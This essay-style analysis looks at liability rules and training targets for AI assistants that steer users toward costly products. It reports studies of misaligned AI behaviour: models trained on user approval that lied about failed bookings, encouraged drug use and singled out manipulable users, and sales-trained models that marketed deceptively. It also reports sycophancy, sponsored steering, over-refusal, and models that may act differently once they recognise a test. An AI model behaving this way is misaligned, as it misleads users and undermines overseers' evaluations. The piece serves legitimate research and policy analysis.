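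Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) deals with third parties who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who will not sign false accounts. Kraakman thought it made sense to hold them liable under four conditions:

- Ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoers.
- The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to intervene.
- They can reliably prevent the misconduct, even if wrongdoers look for other help.
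- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

A fraudulent fund run from abroad may meet all four conditions. Prosecutors may never reach the seller, the commission discourages the provider from looking closely, and the provider can easily check a regulator's list of authorized firms. The third condition is doubtful, because the seller could pay a different assistant's provider. If the fund is expensive but not fraudulent, there may be no misconduct for a gatekeeper to stop, and the argument for liability has to rest on the provider's own advice.

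### When both parties can check

Calabresi's approach is hardest to apply when both parties should take care. Suppose an assistant prepares orders that sometimes contain a mistake that costs the user $2,500. The provider can check each order for $2. The user can also check each order, but this takes $20 worth of her time.

expected cost = cost of checks + (chance of loss × $2,500)

| Who checks | Cost of checks | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
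|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $250 | $250 |
| Provider only | $2 | 4% | $100 | $102 |
| User only | $20 | 5% | $125 | $145 |
| Both | $22 | 3% | $75 | $97 |

The provider is much the cheaper checker, but the total is lowest when both check. The liability rule determines whether they will.

If the provider is never liable, it skips the check to save $2. The user bears any loss, so she spends $20 to cut her expected loss from $250 to $125.

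If the provider is always liable, the user gets her money back whatever happens and has no reason to check. The provider spends $2 to cut its expected payments from $250 to $100.

If the provider is liable only for negligence, it pays for a loss only when it has failed to check, so it spends the $2 on checking. The user bears the remaining losses, so she spends $20 to cut her expected loss from $100 to $75.

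| Rule | Who checks | Provider's cost | User's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No provider liability | User | $0 | $145 | $145 |
| Full provider liability | Provider | $102 | $0 | $102 |
| Provider negligence | Both | $2 | $95 | $97 |

Under equal duties of care, as under the negligence rule, the provider pays only if it breaches its duty. In this example, the user's check saves only $5 if the provider has already checked, while the provider's check saves $48 even if the user is careful. An order page is worth having, but it is a poor substitute for the provider's check.

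Negligence has the lowest total cost but leaves the user with almost all of it. Three users in every hundred lose $2,500 and recover nothing. To protect those users, a legislature could make the provider fully liable but deny compensation to users who did not check. Both sides would then check, and the total would again be $97, but the provider would bear $77 of it. The provider would probably pass much of that on through higher prices to customers, who would in effect be buying insurance.

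### When the ranking changes

These results depend on several assumptions. Both parties know the risks and care only about their expected costs. Courts can tell whether the provider checked, compensation is complete, and lawsuits cost nothing. The numbers of users and orders stay the same under every rule.

The example's weakest assumption is that the user will check. After the provider has checked, she spends $20 to avoid $25 in expected losses. If the time her check takes is worth more than $25, or if automation bias makes the check lower the risk by less than 0.8 percentage points, she will sensibly skip it. The cost is then $102 under both negligence and full liability.

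People may also skip a worthwhile check. If half of all users click without looking, the average cost rises to $197.50 with no provider liability, compared with $99.50 under a negligence rule. Leaving the loss with users is therefore risky unless they check.

The best rule also depends on how much the provider's check costs. If it cost between $45 and $50, full liability would be more expensive than no liability, though negligence would still be cheapest. Above $50, the check would not be worth doing for users who check for themselves, and no liability would be best. The check might cost that much if the provider had to investigate each user's private circumstances.

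Legal costs could reverse the ranking of the other two rules. Suppose everyone who loses money makes a claim, and each claim costs $100 to administer under full liability. Arguing about negligence costs more, and if each dispute costs over $300, full liability becomes cheaper overall. If courts cannot tell whether the provider checked, the provider may not check, and the negligence rule then results in the same $145 cost as no liability.

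Ana's case differs from the example in two ways. Her $2,500 exit charge goes to the fund, so it is a loss to her but not to society as a whole, whereas in the example the money is lost to everyone. Her provider also has a reason not to check even if checking is free, because it loses a $500 commission whenever a check stops a sale. A duty of care therefore has to make carelessness cost the provider more than that commission.

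### Recent proposals

Yao's proposal could help courts find out what the provider did. Besides the approval step for high-risk acts, its "Reasonable Agent" standard would require visible sources and uncertainty, regular checks that the AI is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court could hold missing logs against the company that should have kept them. When a person follows an AI's advice, Yao would place more responsibility on the provider if it concealed uncertainty, and more on the user if they ignored clear warnings.

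This works well for a false answer, such as an invented court case that a lawyer cites. It fits Ana's case less well because Yao relies on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires false information, and everything the assistant told her may have been true. The list of required disclosures also doesn't mention commissions. A version for shopping and investment would need to add who paid for the recommendation.

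Hilbert divides an AI system into five layers of human decisions: setting its objective, training it, deploying it, prompting it, and watching for harm afterwards. Each party's share of responsibility depends on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert compares a company that makes a loaded die, and so chooses the result, with one that makes a fair die and chooses only the odds.

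A provider that instructed its assistant to favor the 2% fund biased its advice. Ana only asked where to invest, so her intention had little to do with the fund's price. If the model picked up a preference for heavily advertised funds without such an instruction, the provider's responsibility would depend on whether it should have foreseen and tested for the problem. Hilbert's method gives a sensible ranking of responsibility, but a court would still have to convert that ranking into percentages without a formula.

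Tschider goes furthest toward equal duties. Companies would have to design AI to be safe even if no human supervises it, and they could rely on a human only after properly preparing that person for the job. The law would not enforce some contract terms that shift liability to users, and people harmed by violations could sue, though not under strict liability. In the worked example, the provider would always make its $2 check. The approach is less suitable for matters of preference, where a provider cannot know whether an order is right until the user has looked at it.

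Mukherjee and Chang's no-fault approach is meant for cases where nobody can separate the contributions, but here a log would show that the assistant chose the fund and Ana approved it.

The proposals would probably treat Ana's loss as follows. The last column covers the case where the order page shows the commission, the charges and the cheaper fund.

| Proposal | If the commission is hidden | If the order page shows everything |
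|---|---|---|
| Yao | Mostly the provider, if the standard covers commissions | Mostly Ana |
| Hilbert | Mostly the provider | Shared, with a larger part for Ana |
| Tschider | The provider, if the law covers financial loss | Still the provider, unless it prepared Ana to judge the order |
| Burgess | Ana, unless the provider was negligent | Ana |
| The Regulatory Review | Whoever existing law makes liable | Probably Ana |

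The last column depends on how well disclosure works. If fund buyers respond to labels as little as the book shoppers did, making Ana bear the loss whenever a label appears would leave the provider with little reason to stop steering.

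## What an AI should be trained to do when the user takes the final step

A developer can train its model not to steer people like Ana even if no law would make the developer pay for their losses. To do so, it needs an alignment target, which is the behavior it wants the AI to show. It can describe that behavior in a written specification or build it into the score that training is designed to raise. A carelessly chosen target can repeat the law's weakest feature, which is that harm becomes someone else's responsibility once the user has clicked.

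### OpenAI's Model Spec

The newest version of OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI organized the new text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it line by line with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

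The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Its root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, then the instructions of companies that build products on OpenAI's models (the Spec calls them developers, though they are deployers in Ana's case), and then the user's instructions. Many of the Spec's own rules have only user-level authority, so they apply unless a user or deployer explicitly sets them aside.

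### Rules for acting

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out detailed rules for an assistant that acts on a user's behalf (OpenAI, 2025). Before a complex task, the assistant and the user must agree on what the assistant may try to do, how much money, time or data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. In the Spec's example, a user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. The assistant first repeats back the dates, the hotel area, the $4,000 budget and the 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections. It may not go beyond what was agreed, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. An agent that followed this rule would not have agreed to the Davos sponsorship while its user was asleep.

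Within the scope of its task, the assistant should keep side effects small and prefer steps it can reverse. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. When an instruction looks mistaken, or may have come from a malicious web page, the assistant should ask the user before doing anything that could have serious consequences.

The same version warns against asking for confirmation too often, because repeated confirmation of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fits this concern. Agreeing on a scope at the start avoids some of these requests.

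In the 2026 version, OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this change. OpenAI also added a note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This most obviously covers handing a forbidden task to another program. It could also cover an assistant that is not allowed to buy a fund and instead persuades Ana to buy it, but that reading is strained.

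### Rules for advising

The rules for acting would have helped Ana little, because her assistant spent nothing and she approved the order. The rules for advising are more relevant to her problem. Under the 2025 version, the model must not pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. In the example, a user on the free plan is curious about upgrading but short of money. The approved answer compares the plans and says that the free one may be enough. Because of the possible conflict of interest, the model may steer people toward paying only if that clearly fits their goals and circumstances. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents this as a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

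If Ana used ChatGPT and OpenAI collected the $500, this rule would forbid the model from favoring the 2% fund to earn that money. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if a brokerage had built the assistant on OpenAI's model and kept the commission, since the rule mentions only the revenue of model providers. Elsewhere in the 2025 version, a store tells the assistant not to bring up other stores and to steer conversations back to the store's products, and the approved answer follows those instructions. Shoppers expect this from a store's own chatbot, but not from an assistant like Ana's.

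OpenAI defends the freedom it gives deployers by arguing that those who restrict users too much will lose business to competitors. Competition may discourage restrictions that users can see, but it is a weak safeguard against hidden steering, which most of the book shoppers failed to notice.

The Spec has also prohibited the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts, and from giving detailed, actionable steps for seriously harmful activities. The model can still discuss dangerous subjects in neutral, factual terms. The rule against actionable steps limits facilitated harm directly, because in such cases the model supplies the information and somebody else does the damage.

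In 2026 OpenAI added a default on human agency to its Model Spec, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. It can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. This is good guidance for Ana's case. The model should mention the 0.1% fund and the exit charge, then let her buy whichever fund she wants.

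Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, holds direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through a third party's free actions. It gives the example of a locksmith who breaks into a house, who is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The comparison is sensible for a class open to everybody, but it would be less persuasive if the teacher had suggested which house to break into.

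### When a target counts only executed harm

A discount for facilitated harm can be written as a weight. Suppose that training gives each response this score:

score = benefit − direct harm − w × facilitated harm

Direct harm always counts in full, while facilitated harm counts in full if w is 1 and not at all if w is 0. In the table, an assistant can execute an order, steer the user into placing it, or offer a neutral comparison. The last row covers a separate request for a useful answer that some people will misuse, such as how a common scam works. The numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

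| Response | Benefit | Harm | Score at w = 0 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute the order | 10 | 8, direct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steer the user into it | 9 | 7.2, facilitated | 9 | 4.68 | 3.24 | 1.8 |
| Compare neutrally | 6 | 1, facilitated | 6 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5 |
| Give the useful answer | 3 | 4, facilitated | 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1 |

At w = 0, steering scores best by a wide margin. Its benefit and harm are both 90% of the figures for executing, as they would be if nine out of ten users did what the assistant urged. So a target that penalizes only executed harm prevents just a tenth of the harm here. Worse, it gives the model a reason to prefer persuading people over acting for them, since the model loses 8 points for making a bad purchase itself and none for persuading the user to make the same purchase.

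Raising the weight w above 3 ÷ 6.2, or about 0.48, fixes this, because the neutral comparison's score (6 − w) is then higher than the score for steering (9 − 7.2w). But raising w also lowers the score for the useful answer, which is 3 − 4w. Refusing scores 0, so the model refuses once w exceeds 0.75.

Any weight between 0.48 and 0.75 gets both cases right, but that range depends entirely on these numbers. If steering caused a harm of 4 instead of 7.2, the model would choose the neutral comparison only when w exceeded 1, and it would stop giving the useful answer at a much lower weight, so no single weight would work for both cases. A developer facing millions of different requests can't expect one weight to work for all of them.

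The underlying problem is that the formula includes only the amounts of benefit and expected harm. If those amounts are equal, a manipulative sales pitch and an honest explanation get the same score at every value of w.

It would be better to use two weights for harm, 1 when the assistant steers the user and 0.5 when it informs them. Steering then scores 1.8, the neutral comparison 5.5 and the useful answer 1, so the model compares neutrally and answers the question. Two decent reasons for the lower weight on informing are that people who misuse an honest answer do so for their own purposes, and that they could often have found the information elsewhere. Neither reason excuses harm that the assistant itself promoted. The chance that the user will not click does not justify a lower weight, because the expected harm already includes it.

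The result also depends on what counts as a benefit. If 4 of steering's 9 points came from commission and the developer excluded it, steering would score 5 and lose to the comparison even at w = 0. But excluding commission only addresses steering that earns the provider money, and a developer using two weights still has to distinguish steering responses from informing ones.

### Measuring harm against a default

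In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson count a person as harmed if they end up worse off than they would have been under a chosen default action, such as giving no treatment.

harm = the larger of 0 and (outcome under the default − actual outcome)

In their medical example, half of all patients survive an illness without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without treatment. An objective that measures only survival scores the drugs equally. Subtracting a penalty for counterfactual harm gives the first a higher score.

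The calculation depends on which fund each saver would choose with the chatbot's promotion and which without it, and nobody observes both. In the fund experiment, the promotion raised the share choosing the worse fund from 36.3% to 64.8%. Assume that savers like Ana react the same way and that the worse fund costs each of them $950 in the first year. If the promotion never put anybody off that fund, it harmed 28.5% of savers, for an average harm of about $271 across all savers. But the same percentages would result if it moved everyone who would otherwise have chosen the better fund, 63.7% of the total, to the worse one and moved nearly all the others the opposite way. The average harm would then be about $605. An experiment that shows each person only one version cannot determine which figure is right.

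The choice of default matters as much. The average harm is at least $521 if the default is a chatbot that recommends the better fund. If the default is silence, an assistant that leaves the 0.1% fund off its list may do no harm, because Ana would not have heard of that fund from a silent assistant either. That result seems wrong for a product people consult to learn their options. A competent, neutral comparison is the fairer default for an adviser, but somebody must then decide what it contains, which is much of the original problem.

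### Objectives that ignore influence through the user

A developer could instead remove the model's incentive to steer the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Their method is for parts of the world, such as people's opinions, that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, which they call delicate. The training objective gives the AI no credit for effects it achieves by changing these delicate parts. Roughly, it scores each action as if the person's opinions had developed without the AI's influence.

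With the same experimental percentages, an assistant rewarded with the $500 commission on the 2% fund would earn an average of $324 per saver by promoting that fund and $50 by promoting the cheaper one. A path-specific objective would instead base the reward on the share of savers who would have bought the 2% fund without advice. The assistant would be credited with $181.50 per saver whichever fund it promoted, so it would gain nothing by steering savers.

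To apply this method, the developer needs a causal model that separates the path through Ana's beliefs from other paths, and an estimate of what she would have done without advice. Removing the incentive to influence her also does not remove the influence, since a model may still push expensive funds because its training data was full of advertisements for them. Farquhar and colleagues' method is safest for things that are hard to change by accident, which a saver's view of two unfamiliar funds is not.

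The more serious limit is that good advice also works by changing what people believe. If the reward were the money Ana saves, and the objective ignored any effect that came through her beliefs, the AI would get no reward for telling her about the 0.1% fund. A developer should therefore not apply the method to every reward. The developer could ignore commissions, clicks and time spent in the chat, and reward the comparison, as graded by someone who knows both funds and does not see which one Ana buys.

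### Defining manipulation and intent

Neither method defines manipulation. Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger find in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that definitions usually draw on the system's incentives, its intent, how covert the influence is, and the harm it does. They suggest that a system manipulates when it acts as if it were trying to change a person intentionally and covertly.

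*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Ward and colleagues, offers a test for intent that doesn't depend on finding a human state of mind. On its account, an agent intends an outcome if producing that outcome was a reason for its choice, meaning that another choice would have been just as good had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. A tester could tell Ana's assistant that her order for the 2% fund was already final and see whether it still disparaged the cheaper one. If it stopped, that would be evidence that it had been disparaging the cheaper fund to get the order.

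The test needs controlled comparisons, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes them as tests. The test also can't detect a habit that is the same in both conditions. If a model learned a salesman's style from its training data and disparages the cheaper fund whether or not the order is final, it would pass the test and Ana would still lose $950.

Banning influence only when it is covert is also awkward. In the book experiment, the chatbot that hid its persuasion was less effective than the one that didn't, so a training target that banned only concealed influence would permit the more powerful kind. But banning all deliberate influence would prevent an assistant from urging a sick user to see a doctor. Anthropic's constitution suggests a middle course, treating it as a warning sign if the model would not be comfortable telling the person how it was trying to influence them. An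 assistant could comfortably say "I mentioned the fees because they are twenty times higher," but not "I left out the other fund because it pays us nothing."

### What models learn from approval

Developers rarely intend to train a manipulative model, but they may do so by rewarding answers that users like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training small models on the approval of simulated users who wanted bookings, personal advice or emotional support. The models reliably learned harmful ways of winning approval. One learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking system had returned an error. Another encouraged a simulated recovering addict to take methamphetamine.

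Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward manipulation, the models learned to recognize them and treat everyone else normally. This is a problem for anyone who relies on average scores, because a model can look safe in nearly every conversation. Adding safety training, or having another model filter out bad examples, sometimes helped and sometimes made the manipulation subtler. Language models played the users, so the exact rates may not carry over to people.

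Competition for customers has a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, training increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Like Ana, the simulated customers took the final step themselves. Their choices were the training signal, so the models learned to write whatever led customers to buy.

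A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

Asking users for approval later should help. Ana might rate her assistant highly on the day she buys the fund and quite differently after a year of charges. *RLHS* (2025), by Liang and colleagues, tested a version of this idea by showing evaluators simulated consequences before they rated the advice. In shopping, restaurant and course-selection tasks, models trained on these ratings served users substantially better than models trained on immediate ratings. A developer using this method for investment advice would have to want to find out about slow-building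 costs such as fees, and its simulations would have to be good enough to include them.

### Targets drawn from law

A developer could also take its training target from the law instead of inventing one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems that follow legal rules, interpret instructions the way lawyers interpret texts, or borrow legal structures for dealing with problems such as trust. Its main argument is that law has more legitimacy, because legislatures and courts in democracies are publicly accountable for the rules they make, while a company writes its specification largely by itself.

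One option they describe is for an AI to follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same work, whether or not those rules legally bind the AI or its provider. This would help Ana considerably, because an assistant trained to the standard of a human broker would disclose the commission and consider cheaper funds even if its provider had never registered with anyone. But the developer has to choose which human role to use as the standard, and the choice matters because a friend who recommends a fund over dinner, for example, owes Ana almost nothing.

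The developer also has to choose which country's law the AI should follow. Kolt and colleagues list the location of the servers, the developer, the deployer, the user and other people affected as possible grounds for choosing. Not all legal concepts transfer to AI, since intent and similar ideas were made for human minds. Kolt and colleagues see the law as a minimum standard for good behavior, so a developer can ask for more.

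*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe and colleagues, focuses on agents that act. It argues that developers should design them to refuse seriously illegal actions, even when the person they work for orders them to act. This would stop an agent from sending fraudulent letters to the neighbor. It would do little more to protect Ana, because buying an expensive fund is legal.

A duty of loyalty is nearly the opposite of the law-following approach. Aguirre and colleagues proposed in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that designers should treat loyalty to the user as a goal and make conflicts of interest clear. This directly addresses the hidden commission, and it applies to advice as well as action. But an assistant loyal only to its user would also help him cheat the neighbor. The law-following approach limits loyalty to protect other people, so the two work better together than alone.

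One objection to all such targets is that much of the law was made to settle losses after they occur, not to tell people how to behave. In 1984, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished conduct rules, which are addressed to the public, from decision rules, which are addressed to the officials who judge the public's conduct. "Do not take a secret commission" is a conduct rule, while "Reduce the damages by the victim's share of the fault" is a decision rule. An assistant that used the second rule as guidance would learn that misleading a careless customer costs less in damages than misleading a careful one.

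A model trained to minimize its provider's expected liability would learn other bad habits, such as leaving the last click to the user and not looking for regulators' warnings, because both help its provider in court. It would often still steer customers toward products that earn its provider a commission, because the commission can far exceed the expected liability. If one misled customer in a hundred sued and recovered $950, the expected cost would be $9.50 per misled customer, ignoring legal fees, compared with a $500 commission.

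This is a good objection to copying liability rules into a training objective, but it is weaker against duties that already describe conduct, such as disclosing a conflict of interest or considering a cheaper equivalent. The prospect of damages also guides behavior, as Calabresi's theory assumes, but it is meant to influence the company that designs the assistant. The company can respond by training the assistant to compare funds honestly, which doesn't require the assistant to estimate what Ana might win in court.

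### Tests of current models

A published target protects users only as far as models follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In March 2026, the company released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI interprets the results as broad improvement over time, but attributes a small part of the gain to judging older models by newer rules.

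Outside researchers have found gaps between several companies' published specifications and how their models behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements of intended behavior from the developers' own specifications, using each developer's models as judges. It found differences in compliance of up to 20 percentage points. A developer's own model is a lenient judge if it shares the fault being tested, but using it makes it hard for the developer to object that an outsider misread the specification.

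Tests of steering itself are less encouraging. *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran and colleagues, tested 14 models with 660 prompts for manipulative patterns such as favoring the developer's own products, flattering users or trying to keep them talking. These patterns appeared in 48% of responses on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. The benchmark counts some fairly innocent behavior, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, so the average overstates how often users would be misled about a purchase.

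*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Sturgeon and colleagues, tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, for example by asking clarifying questions and leaving important choices to the user. Overall, support was low to moderate. Anthropic's models had the best overall score but were the worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values. A developer can evidently succeed at one part of respecting people's choices while neglecting another, and an overall score would hide this.

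In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested conflicts of interest in the situations closest to Ana's. Most of the models put the company's interests ahead of the user's in many of the conflicts. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases, and GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with a sponsored option in 94%. Both models have since been replaced, so these figures describe late 2025 better than the end of 2026. Still, they show that ordinary training to be helpful was not enough to make most of the models consistently loyal to the user when a sponsor was involved.

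A developer could cut steering by making its model refuse more, so tests should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (2025), by Cui and colleagues, contains 80,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are not. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Most developers appeared to be raising or lowering their models' overall tendency to refuse without making them much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

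OpenAI tried to avoid that trade-off in GPT-5 with a method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Earlier training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then answer fully or refuse. The new method assesses the answer instead of the request. A user who asks exactly how much energy will ignite a particular firework might be planning a display or a bomb, so the model can withhold the figures and still explain how professionals get them safely. The training reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a dangerous answer gets a low reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets a low reward because it is unhelpful. OpenAI's researchers found that the method made models both safer and more helpful on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

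That is real progress on hazardous information, where the model's contribution can be judged from its answer, but it does less for Ana. A grader who read only an accurate description of the 2% fund would have no reason to mark the answer down. To catch the omission, the grader would have to know that the 0.1% fund existed and that somebody was paying for the recommendation. A simple test is to ask the assistant Ana's question twice, changing only which fund pays the commission, and see whether the recommendation changes.
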